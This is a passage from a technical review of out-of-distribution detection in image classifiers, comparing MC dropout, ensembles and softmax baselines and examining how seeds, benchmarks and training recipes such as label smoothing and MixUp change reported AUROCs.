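| Fashion-MNIST, five classes | 94.2% | 86.7% | 89.9% | 91.6% |
| MNIST | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 75.1% |
| MNIST, five classes | 99.8% | 97.4% | 97.7% | 97.1% |

Mutual information had the highest average on the two clothing networks and the lowest on the two digit networks. Four networks are too few to establish a rule, and clothing differs from digits in more ways than ambiguity. Even on the five-class clothing network, mutual information scored 87.3% on Gaussian noise, compared with 99.8% for MSP.

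Vernekar and colleagues object to using Bayesian uncertainty for OOD detection because they think it describes uncertainty only within the training distribution, but their own results are mixed. With clothing as training data and digits as OOD data, mutual information reached 93.5%, compared with 76.7% for ODIN, even though they had tuned ODIN's pixel change separately for each OOD dataset. Their objection is still a valid warning that the dropout passes are not guaranteed to disagree on unfamiliar inputs, as the noise results show.

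### A comparison on CIFAR-10

In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. For MC dropout, he placed a dropout layer with a rate of 0.5 before the last layer, ran 20 passes and scored each input by mutual information. He also tested a deep ensemble of five networks, scoring each input by how much their probabilities varied. The OOD data were house numbers, 50 classes of CIFAR-100 without a direct counterpart in CIFAR-10, and Gaussian noise.

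| Method | Accuracy | House numbers | CIFAR-100 classes | Noise | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.1% | 85.9% | 82.7% | 91.4% | 86.7% |
| MC dropout | 93.0% | 87.5% | 83.9% | 90.5% | 87.3% |
| Deep ensemble | 95.3% | 87.7% | 87.8% | 89.3% | 88.3% |

MC dropout improved average AUROC by less than one point, and this gain may not come from the repeated forward passes. Ray trained the dropout network separately, and it was about six points more accurate than the MSP network. Galil and colleagues found that more accurate networks tend to detect unfamiliar classes better, so the dropout network might have had the higher AUROC with plain MSP too. Computing MSP on the dropout network, with dropout off, would have shown whether it did.

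The gap between MSP and MC dropout is also several times smaller than the spread Ray found between seeds. He trained the default version of his own detector, which uses the same kind of network, with five seeds, and its average AUROC ranged from 92.1% to 94.5%. He ran MC dropout with only one seed.

MC dropout beat MSP on house numbers and CIFAR-100 classes but was slightly worse on noise. The deep ensemble and EpiNet showed the same pattern. EpiNet adds a small network with random inputs to the classifier and also uses mutual information. All three scores measure disagreement between predictions. MSP's advantage on noise was much smaller than in the MNIST test.

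Energy and ODIN did better on average than MC dropout, without repeated dropout passes. Using the MSP network, energy had an average AUROC of 88.0% and ODIN 88.7%, though both did worse than MSP on house numbers. MC dropout's small average gain over MSP is a weak reason to choose it when scores that need less computation gain more on the same test.

### Averaging and disagreement

Kalita and Singh compared averaging with disagreement in a closely related setting, altering the images instead of applying dropout masks to the network. They did not test MC dropout itself as a detector. On 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, average confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image detected the classifier's errors with an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 92.0% for MSP. The share of copies that kept the same predicted class had an AUROC of only 78.1%.

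They also used that share to detect OOD images. It scored 68.4% on house numbers and 72.5% on CIFAR-100, while MSP scored 89.0% and 85.3%. The scores were low partly because six altered copies allow only seven possible values, so many images tie, as they also do with variation ratio in MC dropout. One version of their score, which also used changes in confidence, beat MSP on house numbers with 91.0%. This version used only random pixel noise, and it fell slightly short of MSP on CIFAR-100.

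Kalita and Singh's theory helps explain why disagreement often adds so little. They define the margin as the gap between the two largest logits and prove that a change can alter the predicted class only if

margin ≤ √2 × distance between the old and new logits

The logits (5, 3, 0) have a margin of 2. If they move to (4.5, 3.5, 0), the distance is 0.71 and the right-hand side of the inequality is 1, which is less than the margin, so the prediction cannot change. If they move to (3.9, 4.1, 0), the distance is 1.56 and the right-hand side is 2.2, which is more than the margin, so the prediction can change. In this case it changes from the first class to the second.

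The proof uses only the two sets of logits, so it also applies when a dropout mask causes the change. Disagreement between passes therefore partly measures the margin, which a single pass already provides with less computation. Disagreement adds information only if dropout moves the logits of unfamiliar images further than those of familiar images with the same margin. Inputs A and B in the earlier two-unit example differed in this way, but real images need not.

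Kalita and Singh found that, among their altered images with similar margins, the distance the logits moved separated right predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 51.5%, barely better than chance. Testing how well the distance the logits move between dropout passes separates familiar from unfamiliar images with similar margins would show whether the passes contain information that the margin lacks.

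Too much dropout can also make predictions less accurate. In a separate experiment, Kalita and Singh retrained the last layer of a ResNet-20 and kept dropout active during testing, with one pass per image. Accuracy was 86.7% at a dropout rate of 0.5 and 42.9% at 0.9, compared with 92.1% for a fully trained layer without dropout. Averaging many passes should recover some of the lost accuracy, but a detector that uses a high dropout rate and few passes relies on poor predictions.

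### Deep ensembles

The networks in a deep ensemble start from different random weights, so they can learn different features. One network may classify an unfamiliar image as a truck and another may classify it as a ship. Dropout before the last layer cannot produce this kind of disagreement, because every pass uses the same features.

Ray's results fit this difference. On the CIFAR-100 classes, the ensemble improved on MSP by 5.1 points and MC dropout by 1.2. On house numbers, the two gains were almost equal. Pearce and colleagues found that shared features caused much of the loss on CIFAR-10, and a method with several sets of features should be able to reduce that loss. But the ensemble was also the most accurate of the three classifiers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of different features.

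Kalita and Singh trained five separate last layers on the same frozen network and averaged their outputs. This raised the AUROC for detecting errors only from 85.1% to 85.4%. They note that such an ensemble is less diverse than one of fully separate networks. The small gain is indirect evidence that varying only the last layer achieves little, whether the variation comes from training or from dropout.

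Ensembles can also do worse than MSP, as they do on noise in Ray's results. His ensemble score measures only the variation between networks, so noise would look familiar if all five networks were uncertain in the same way. The entropy of the ensemble's average output might have avoided this poor result, but he reports only the variation score. Hofman and colleagues' finding that a deep ensemble clearly beat a single network on far OOD data therefore does not necessarily apply to every ensemble score or every kind of far OOD input.

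### The cost of repeated passes

MC dropout saves training compared with an ensemble, but it can take much more computation for each image.

| Method | Networks to train and store | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 1 | 1 |
| MC dropout before the last layer, 20 passes | 1 | 1, with the last layer repeated 20 times |
| MC dropout throughout the network, 30 passes | 1 | 30 |
| Deep ensemble of five networks | 5 | 5 |

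Repeating only the last layer takes very little computation. In Ray's ResNet-18, that layer connects 512 features to ten classes, so one pass through it takes 5,120 multiplications and twenty passes take about 100,000. A single convolution in the network's first stage, with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 1,024 image positions, takes about 38 million. The extra computation is therefore not a serious objection to MC dropout when dropout acts only at the end of the network, although the possible benefit is also smaller.

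With dropout near the input, a system that classifies 3,000 images a second using one pass per image would manage about 100 using 30 passes, unless it has spare hardware. Sjögren and Trygg (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, warn that methods with repeated passes are of limited use in real-time systems and on devices with little computing power. They also note that such Bayesian methods restrict how one builds or trains the network, whereas MSP works with any softmax classifier. They included MSP in their tests because they often find it in deployed systems.

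The number of runs gives only a rough estimate of the delay. Kalita and Singh's image-altering method needs seven runs per image but took 8 to 15 times as long as a single run. Some of the extra time presumably goes into altering the images, which MC dropout does not do. An operator still has to measure the delay on the hardware that will run the system.

Using MC dropout only on images with low MSP saves computation. If one image in ten needs 30 more passes, the average is four passes per image instead of 30. But MC dropout is then never applied to unfamiliar images that a single pass classifies confidently. In the sphere test, MSP could barely distinguish the unfamiliar images from clothing, while MC dropout detected them, so an MSP filter would have accepted many of the images that MC dropout was best at catching.

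## How far apart are the published numbers for the same baseline?

Published AUROCs for softmax confidence range from 76.6% to 93.0% with CIFAR-10 as training data and the house numbers of SVHN as OOD images. Differences between networks explain part of this range, and the random seed in training could explain much of the rest.

### One pair of datasets

Pearce and colleagues collected earlier results in a table. For this pair, they list figures from Lee and colleagues (2018), van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020), Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), and Mukhoti and colleagues (2021). The table omits the networks, training and number of runs behind these figures.

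Two other studies repeated the training. *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* (Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, 2023) measured how much small experimental choices change detection results. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (Zhan, Zhou and Shen, 2026) compared its proposed loss (the quantity that training minimises) with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. From the second paper, the table includes only the cross-entropy result.

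| Source | Network | Accuracy | Runs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | not listed | not listed | not listed | 89.9% |
| van Amersfoort and colleagues | not listed | not listed | not listed | 90.6% |
| Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika | not listed | not listed | not listed | 91.8% |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | not listed | not listed | not listed | 93.0% |
| Szyc and colleagues | ResNet, first code version | 94.5% | 1 | 89.4% |
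| Szyc and colleagues | ResNet, second code version | 93.6% | 1 | 85.3% |
| Szyc and colleagues | ResNet, third code version | 92.9% | 1 | 76.6% |
| Szyc and colleagues | ResNet, ten seeds | 92.7% | 10 | 85.8% ± 1.1 |
| Zhan and colleagues | ResNet-50 or VGG-19 | – | 5 | 88.2% ± 3.2 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs. Szyc and colleagues trained on randomly cropped and mirrored images, stopped when the training loss no longer improved, and tested on equal numbers of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. Zhan and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and used several additional kinds of random image changes.

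The four figures from the compilation lie within 3.1 points of each other. All four use the same two datasets, but the networks and the scoring method may differ. Pearce and colleagues use "softmax" for both MSP and entropy. In their own ResNet-18 tests, entropy scored 0.3 points higher than MSP with CIFAR-10 as training data and 2.0 points higher with CIFAR-100.

The widest gap in the table comes from three public implementations of ResNet. Their accuracies differ by 1.6 points, but their AUROCs differ by 12.8. With CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the AUROCs of the same three networks differed by only three points. ResNet was designed for larger photographs, and programmers who adapt it to CIFAR-10's tiny images make different changes to its filters, pooling and number of layers, so the name "ResNet" in a results table doesn't fully identify the network.

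### "Various" datasets

For CIFAR-10 against "various" OOD datasets, Pearce and colleagues list 96.0% from Hendrycks and Gimpel and 77.6% from Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika. These results, published three years apart, are not repeated measurements, so the 18-point difference does not show that the baseline got worse.

The figures average over different images. Hendrycks and Gimpel's result averages 95% on scenes and 97% on Gaussian noise. The compilation doesn't name the datasets behind the later average, but it lists a result from the same paper of 91.8% on house numbers. The low average may come from harder OOD images rather than an unusually weak baseline.

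Changing one dataset can noticeably change an average. The ResNet-18 networks that Pearce and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had a mean MSP AUROC of 85.4% over four OOD datasets. The AUROC on MNIST was 82.2%, and leaving it out would raise the mean to 86.5%.

### Figures for MC dropout

Few published MC dropout results use the same pair of datasets. Pearce and colleagues list one AUROC for MC dropout, from Malinin and Gales (2018). The next table adds results from studies already discussed.

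| Training data | OOD data | Source | Softmax confidence | MC dropout | Known settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Omniglot | Hendrycks and Gimpel | 96% | – | three layers of 256 units |
| MNIST | Omniglot | Malinin and Gales | 98.8% | 99.2% | not listed |
| MNIST | Omniglot | Vernekar and colleagues | 100.0% | 100.0% | dropout score not named |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | van Amersfoort and colleagues | 84.3% | – | not listed |
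| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | Vernekar and colleagues | 70.6% | 82.2% | dropout score not named |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Ray | 85.9% | 87.5% | ResNet-18, 20 passes, mutual information, one seed for MC dropout |

The Fashion-MNIST rows show why a baseline copied from another paper can mislead. Vernekar and colleagues found MC dropout 11.6 points better than MSP. If they had copied the softmax figure from van Amersfoort and colleagues instead of computing their own, MC dropout would have appeared 2.1 points worse.

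The choice of dropout score can matter even more. For MNIST against Omniglot, Vernekar and colleagues report 100.0% with one dropout score and 84.5% with mutual information, and a reader could reasonably quote either as the "MC dropout" result.

Pearce and colleagues also list 72.6% for softmax confidence and 73.5% for MC dropout from Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), but these are accuracies, not AUROCs. If ID and OOD scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, and both groups are equally large, a detector with an AUROC of 90% can classify at most about 82% of inputs correctly. A detector with an accuracy of 73% is therefore not necessarily worse than one with an AUROC of 80%.

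### Training again with another seed

A seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the training images, among other things. Two networks that differ only in their seeds usually have similar accuracy, because training pushes both towards the correct labels on the same data. Training does not directly determine how the networks respond to images of house numbers.

Zhan and colleagues trained models with five random seeds for each loss. With cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of softmax entropy on SVHN averaged 88.4%, with a standard deviation of 3.43 points, compared with 3.19 points for MSP. On CIFAR-100, both standard deviations were below 0.5 points.

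They report that, with some seeds, the network labelled house numbers confidently, which removed most of the difference in entropy between familiar and unfamiliar images. With their new loss, the deviation for entropy was smaller, at 1.33. They attribute this to the loss dividing each image's predicted probability by the sum over its training batch, so raising confidence on every image brings no benefit.

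Their description of the failures is plausible, but their explanation for the improvement is incomplete. House numbers never appear in the training batches, so the loss cannot directly lower the network's confidence on them. The Brier loss, an older alternative that evaluates each image separately, had an even smaller deviation of 0.50.

A standard deviation from five runs is also imprecise. If results follow a normal distribution, an observed value of 3.43 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 2 to 10. The number after ± also means different things in different papers. Pearce and colleagues give 85.4% ± 1.1 for MSP on CIFAR-10, where 1.1 is the standard error (the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs). With five runs, the standard deviation is about 2.5.

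The four compiled figures for house numbers have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, which is within the range that Szyc and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues found between seeds. Chance alone could explain the disagreement if each of the four papers reported a single run, but differences in networks or training would have to explain more of it if they averaged many runs.

### Seeds, splits and rankings

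Szyc and colleagues repeated their experiments with ten seeds, and then with ten random train/test splits of the ID images. They used ResNet for CIFAR-10 and MobileNet for CIFAR-100. They also trained BERT, a language model, to classify news articles as world, sports or business, using eight seeds and taking science and technology articles as OOD inputs. The table gives their results for MSP.

| Training data | OOD data | What varied | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation | Highest minus lowest |
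|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Seed | 85.8% | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Seed | 85.9% | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Seed | 78.1% | 4.2 | 15.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Seed | 76.5% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| News articles | Science and technology | Seed | 71.1% | 11.8 | 35.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Split | 87.0% | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Split | 87.9% | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Split | 82.6% | 7.8 | 22.8 |
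| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Split | 81.4% | 7.8 | 18.1 |

The standard deviation of accuracy was at most 0.5 points in every experiment, so these networks would look interchangeable to a researcher who checked only accuracy.

Changing the seed affected detection of house numbers much more than detection of the other CIFAR dataset, and Zhan and colleagues found the same pattern. One likely reason is that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs resemble each other, so training on one also constrains how a network responds to the other. House numbers look different, so networks that give similar outputs on CIFAR photographs can still give different outputs on house numbers.

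Most benchmarks keep the official split, so the split results do little to explain why published papers disagree. They are more useful to someone who has to divide a new collection of images. The large variation for CIFAR-100 is hard to explain, since the networks' accuracies were so similar.

Szyc and colleagues compared seven detectors, and the ranking often changed. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, MSP ranked between first and third depending on the seed, and between first and sixth depending on the split. In the news experiment, it ranked anywhere from first to last. KNN, which measures an input's distance to nearby training examples in the network's features, could also rank first or last. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN varied by 50 points between seeds.

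Their explanation is that training produces stable boundaries between classes but less stable features. Detectors such as KNN use the features to estimate where the training data lie in about 2,000 dimensions, with only 5,000 images per class. The explanation fits the ResNet results, in which KNN varied far more than MSP, but not the news experiment, in which MSP had the largest standard deviation of the seven detectors even though it builds no model of the training data.

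The limited number of training images may also be less important than they suggest. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, kept a network fixed and repeatedly resampled the images used to fit a detector. For a score based mainly on the distance to the nearest class average, they found that

standard deviation of the score ≈ σ / √n

where n is the number of images in the class and σ is the spread of their features in the direction of the input. With 5,000 images, the score varies by only about 1.4% of σ. KNN works differently, so the formula doesn't settle the matter, but it suggests that changes in the features between training runs caused more of the instability than a shortage of images.

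The choice of OOD images had a much smaller effect. Szyc and colleagues drew 10,000 OOD images at random 100 times, and the AUROC of MSP never varied by more than one point for any pair of datasets. However, the column headings in their main table are in the wrong order. The table lists an AUROC of 78.3% for MSP on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, while their supplement lists 86.7%, which agrees with the seed experiment. Anyone who copied the figure from the main table would understate the baseline's AUROC by about eight points.

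When training stops also matters. Over the last few dozen epochs, accuracy hardly changed, but AUROC on house numbers fluctuated enough to change the detectors' ranking.

### Gains of one to five points

New methods typically improve on softmax confidence by one to five AUROC points, so random variation between training runs can easily hide a real gain or create a false one. Suppose a method is truly three points better than softmax confidence, and a researcher trains one network for each. If single runs have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 3.2, or about 4.5, and the better method will score lower about one time in four. When the standard deviation of single runs is only 1.1 points, this happens about one time in 40.

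Szyc and colleagues compare the variation between runs with the gaps between detectors and conclude that published rankings deserve caution. That caution is justified for results from different networks, but excessive for post-hoc detectors tested on the same networks. A seed that lowers MSP's result will often lower a related detector's result too, and a paired comparison removes this shared change by subtracting one result from the other on each network.

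The following figures are invented to show the effect.

| Network | MSP | New score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 86.0% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 91.0% | 92.5% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 88.0% | 90.5% | 2.5 |
| 4 | 93.0% | 94.5% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 86.0% | 88.5% | 2.5 |
| Mean | 88.4% | 90.4% | 2.0 |

Each score has a standard deviation of more than three points, but the differences between the two scores have a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 1.4 to 2.6 points. If the two columns came from ten unrelated networks, the interval would be about −3 to 7 points, and the same averages would be weak evidence of an improvement.

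In the seed experiments, energy averaged 87.77% and maximum logit 87.74% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, each with a standard deviation of 0.42. But energy ranked first and maximum logit second with all ten seeds. If neither score were better, all ten seeds would give the same order only about once in 500 experiments. The difference is probably real, but 0.03 points is too small to matter in practice. MSP was third every time, nearly two points behind.

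A paired comparison needs both scores computed on the same networks and the same test images. The researcher should decide how many networks to train before seeing the results, and publish the difference between the scores for each network, because separate averages and standard deviations don't show whether the two scores rise and fall together. Testing one network on thousands more images can't replace training more networks, because it doesn't show how a network trained with another seed would behave.

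For MC dropout, the MSP baseline should come from the same dropout-trained network with dropout switched off at test time. The random masks also add variation, which can be measured by repeating the passes with several mask seeds.

Pairing helps less when a new method needs its own training. Even with the same seed, the two training runs soon diverge, so chance affects them differently. With a standard deviation of 3.2 points, a researcher would need about 40 networks per method for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two points at the usual 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, as on some near OOD datasets, a few networks per method would be enough.

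### Common figures from OpenOOD

The OpenOOD benchmark runs many detection methods under the same conditions to make their results comparable. The first version, from 2022, reported only one training run per method. It also allowed some methods to train on OOD images from the same classes as the test images, which made the task much easier. Zhang and colleagues corrected both problems in version 1.5.

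For CIFAR-10, they train on the official 50,000 images, reserve 1,000 of the 10,000 test images for tuning and test on the remaining 9,000. They remove 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the Places365 scene collection because their content overlaps with the known classes. They tune detectors with adjustable settings on separate OOD images whose classes do not appear in the test.

Every post-hoc detector uses the same ResNet-18 networks, trained with cross-entropy for 100 epochs on three seeds. The code and configuration files are public, so others can repeat the runs. For the full ImageNet benchmark, Zhang and colleagues use a public trained network. They also test on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset that takes less computation.

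| Training data | Accuracy | MSP, near OOD | MSP, far OOD | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 88.0% ± 0.25 | 90.7% ± 0.43 | 3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.3% | 80.3% ± 0.11 | 77.8% ± 0.44 | 3 |
| ImageNet-200 | 86.4% | 83.3% ± 0.06 | 90.1% ± 0.09 | 3 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.2% | 76.0% | 85.2% | 1 |

These standard deviations are much smaller than most of those for house numbers. One reason is that each far OOD figure averages several datasets (four for the CIFAR benchmarks), so opposite changes partly cancel. Each standard deviation is also a very rough estimate, because it comes from only three runs. If results are normally distributed, an observed standard deviation of 0.43 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 2.7.

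The gap between Zhang and colleagues' KNN results and those of Szyc and colleagues is too large for either reason to explain. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues report a far OOD AUROC of 93.0% with a standard deviation of 0.14, while Szyc and colleagues found a mean of 76.8% and a standard deviation of 14.9 on house numbers. The groups used different ResNets and training recipes, and Zhang and colleagues' networks were over two points more accurate. The extreme instability that Szyc and colleagues found is therefore specific to particular networks, not a general property of KNN.

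Testing under common conditions also changes how MSP compares with other detectors. On near OOD data for CIFAR-10, only four of the 19 other post-hoc detectors had a higher AUROC than MSP, one of them by just 0.06 points. On far OOD data for ImageNet, 14 of 18 did better than MSP. The gains reported in the papers that introduced these detectors may be correct for their own tests, but many do not carry over to CIFAR-10.

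Some small gains are consistent across versions of one benchmark. Szyc and colleagues quote results from the first version of OpenOOD in which maximum logit leads MSP by 0.9 points on near OOD data for CIFAR-100. In version 1.5, the lead is 0.8 points, several times the standard deviation of either score. On near OOD data for CIFAR-10, though, MSP leads by 0.5 points.

A shared benchmark removes disagreements caused by different code, splits, image selections, tuning rules and training recipes. Results still vary between seeds, but repeated training runs show this variation. The ImageNet figures lack such runs. Everyone who uses the same downloaded network should get nearly the same MSP result, which makes copying errors easy to find but doesn't show how much the result would change if the network were retrained. Results from one training recipe may also not hold for another.

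MC dropout does not appear in the main results of version 1.5. The entry labelled "MCD", which scores 91.0% on near OOD data for CIFAR-10, is a different method by Yu and Aizawa (2019) that trains with OOD images. Researchers who want to compare a new detector with MC dropout on this benchmark have to train the dropout networks and choose their settings themselves.

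## How does the way a model was trained change the result?

A change of training recipe can lower a detector's AUROC by ten points or more, even when the network's architecture and training images stay the same. The software library Torchvision offers two sets of trained weights for ResNet-50. The newer set, v2, classifies 80.9% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.2% for v1. But *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, by Xiong, Xu and Yao, reports that the AUROC of the maximum logit was 83.0% with v1 and only 72.8% with v2. A results table labelled "ResNet-50, ImageNet" could refer to either set of weights.

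### Fifty-six versions of one network

Krumpl and colleagues tested MSP and 20 other detectors on 56 ImageNet networks, all ResNet-50s. One was trained with the original recipe, 22 with various augmentations, which alter the training images, and 15 with adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. Seven learned their features by contrastive or self-supervised methods, mostly without labels, and ten used recent recipes that combine several techniques to raise accuracy. The last had random spatial filters that training left unchanged.

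The eight OOD test sets ranged from ImageNet-like photographs to handwritten digits and synthetic images. The table gives some of Krumpl and colleagues' results, averaged over all detectors and OOD sets.

| Recipe | Accuracy | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 89.1% | 42.1% |
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.6% | 70.6% | 73.2% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% | 40.8% |
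| MixUp | 77.6% | 84.1% | 52.9% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% | 58.9% |
| A1 | 80.1% | 84.7% | 57.9% |
| A1h | 80.2% | 75.7% | 69.1% |
| Torchvision v2 | 80.9% | 74.3% | 62.9% |

AugMix blends several altered versions of one image and keeps its label. MixUp blends two different images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. A1 and A1h are recent training recipes that combine several techniques.

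Only two of the other 55 networks, those trained with AugMix and AutoAugment, had a higher average AUROC than the original. The choice of detectors partly explains this. Krumpl and colleagues note that several detectors performed best or nearly best on the original network, and suggest that the designers had adapted these detectors to it. A training recipe can therefore have a lower average because it departs from the conditions under which researchers developed the detectors.

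### Detection rises and then falls with accuracy

Krumpl and colleagues measured the link between accuracy and AUROC with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was 0.38 for networks with accuracy up to the original network's 76.19%, and −0.08 for networks from that level upwards. Over all networks it was 0.04, which shows neither trend.

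The coefficient of −0.08 understates the fall. Each data point in this calculation is the result for one network, one detector and one category of OOD images, so the large differences between detectors and between categories push the coefficient towards zero. The network averages in the supplement give much stronger correlations, about 0.74 for the 29 networks less accurate than the original and −0.54 for the 26 more accurate ones.

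The networks above 76% accuracy probably detect worse on average because many of their training recipes include techniques that harm detection, not because of their accuracy itself. Krumpl and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy and AUROC within the augmentation, self-supervised and combined-recipe groups. They found one only in the adversarial training group, where stronger attacks during training lowered both. A1 and A1h have almost the same accuracy but differ by nine AUROC points, and AugMix and MixUp differ by more than five.

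### The pairing of recipe and detector

With the v1 weights, the maximum logit has a higher AUROC (83.0%) than KNN (80.6%), which scores an input by its distance to nearby training examples. With the v2 weights, KNN has the higher AUROC, 79.9% to 72.8%, because switching to v2 lowers the maximum logit's AUROC by 10.2 points and KNN's by only 0.7. The effect of the weights therefore depends on the detector, which statisticians call an interaction.

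Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among its sources.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| OOD category | 34.2% |
| Pairing of network and detector | 21.1% |
| Network alone | 9.7% |
| Combination of network, detector and OOD category | 8.7% |
| Detector alone | 7.1% |
| Pairing of detector and OOD category | 5.3% |
| Pairing of network and OOD category | 3.4% |
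| Unexplained | 10.6% |

Four of these rows involve the choice of network, and together they add up to about 43%. The pairing of network and detector accounts for twice as much as the network alone, so the ranking of detectors on one network is a poor guide to their ranking on another.

These shares depend on the test sets. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near OOD images, on which every detector did badly, the OOD category's share fell to about 7% and the pairing's share rose to about 34%. Results often varied most between networks on the extreme and synthetic images, which should be easy. Similarly, in experiments on CIFAR, the seed affected results on house numbers more than on other photographs.

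The study has one network per recipe, so its "network" effects also include chance differences between training runs. Such differences are unlikely to explain ten-point gaps, since MSP varied by less than 0.1 points between seeds on ImageNet-200 in OpenOOD, but they could easily explain the smallest differences in the table of recipes.

### How label smoothing limits the logits

In ordinary training, the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Label smoothing moves a small share β of the target to all K classes equally:

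smoothed target = (1 − β) × original target + β/K

With label smoothing, 1,000 classes and β = 0.1, the target is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others. The softmax matches these targets when the correct logit is ln(0.9001/0.0001), or about 9.1, above each of the others. With ordinary labels, widening this gap always lowers the loss a little, so no gap is optimal.

The gradient of the loss with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus the target, so training raises the logit if the probability is below the target and lowers it if the probability is above. If the network already gives the correct class a probability of 95%, ordinary training raises that class's logit slightly further because the target is 100%, while label smoothing with a target below 95% lowers it.

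Training applies this limit directly only to familiar images, because OOD images don't appear in training. Xiong and colleagues measured the top logits of networks trained on ImageNet-200 and found that label smoothing and MixUp reduced them by a larger percentage on ID images than on OOD images. For example, if an ID image has a top logit of 20 and an OOD image has one of 16, reducing both by 40% gives 12 and 9.6, which keeps their order. If the OOD logit instead falls by only 20%, to 12.8, the detector ranks the OOD image as more familiar.

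Xiong and colleagues prove more generally that if the top logits of ID images start at zero or above and shrink by a larger fraction than those of OOD images, the chance that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image cannot increase. They found by measurement that OOD logits shrink less, and their proof does not explain why.

MSP depends only on the gaps between the logits, but label smoothing limits those gaps too. In tests by Krumpl and colleagues, the v2 network had an accuracy of 81% and a calibration error of 41 percentage points. If the network was underconfident throughout, its average top probability on familiar images was only about 40%. A low average does not by itself make detection worse, but it shows how strongly the training recipe changes the top probability, which MSP uses as its score.

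### MixUp and CutMix

MixUp creates training examples by blending two images x and x′ with labels y and y′:

blended image = (1 − λ)x + λx′

blended label = (1 − λ)y + λy′

For an image that blends 70% dog and 30% cat, the targets are 0.7 and 0.3. The softmax matches them when the "dog" logit is only 0.85 above the "cat" logit, so the network learns to produce smaller gaps on many of its training images.

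Xiong and colleagues also found that the top logits of the blends became harder to tell from those of real OOD images as the mix approached half and half. Training with MixUp brought the scores of ordinary ID images closer to those of the blends, and they argue that it probably brings ID scores closer to OOD scores too.

Krumpl and colleagues examined the internal features of four of their networks, using iNaturalist species photographs as OOD data. ReAct is a detector that caps unusually high feature values before computing its score. The last column gives the average length of the feature vectors for ImageNet images, relative to torchvision v2.

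| Recipe | FPR95, maximum logit | FPR95, ReAct | Feature length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.6% | 16.8% | 2.9 |
| MixUp | 57.7% | 40.5% | 2.2 |
| CutMix | 70.9% | 58.5% | 1.4 |
| Torchvision v2 | 77.5% | 88.6% | 1.0 |

The top logits also covered a narrower range with the newer recipes, and those of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped more. Pearce and colleagues found that OOD images tend to produce shorter feature vectors, which lower MSP. A recipe that shortens the vectors of familiar images may reduce this difference.

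ReAct's performance fell most because it relies on the pattern of strong feature values that the original training recipe produces. Performance fell less for detectors that use distances or statistics of the features. GRAM, which compares correlations between features in several layers, lost only 1.7% on average relative to the original network, and fDBD, which measures distance to the boundaries between classes, lost 2.2%.

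### Finding the cause and repairing it

The v2 recipe changes several things at once, so Xiong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet-200 and added one technique at a time. Random erasing (which blanks out part of an image), random changes to brightness and other image properties, longer training, adjusted weight decay and averaging the weights over time each had little effect on the maximum logit's AUROC. Label smoothing and MixUp clearly lowered it, and together they seem to account for most of the v2 drop. Xiong and colleagues did not test CutMix separately, but its result on ImageNet in the study by Krumpl and colleagues was even worse than MixUp's.

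One repair, AugDelete, keeps the trained features and retrains only the last layer, with ordinary labels and no MixUp. This is fast because the network computes each image's features only once. On ImageNet, retraining on 10% of the training images gave a large improvement, and the benefit levelled off at 20% to 30%.

The next table gives the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. ASH removes and rescales feature values, and NNGuide combines energy with similarity to nearby training examples.

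| Detector | AUROC, v1 | AUROC, v2 | AUROC, v2 repaired | FPR95, v1 | FPR95, v2 | FPR95, v2 repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 83.0% | 72.8% | 83.1% | 53.0% | 84.8% | 63.1% |
| ASH | 84.0% | 53.5% | 81.7% | 49.6% | 90.6% | 65.1% |
| KNN | 80.6% | 79.9% | 79.9% | 52.5% | 55.1% | 55.1% |
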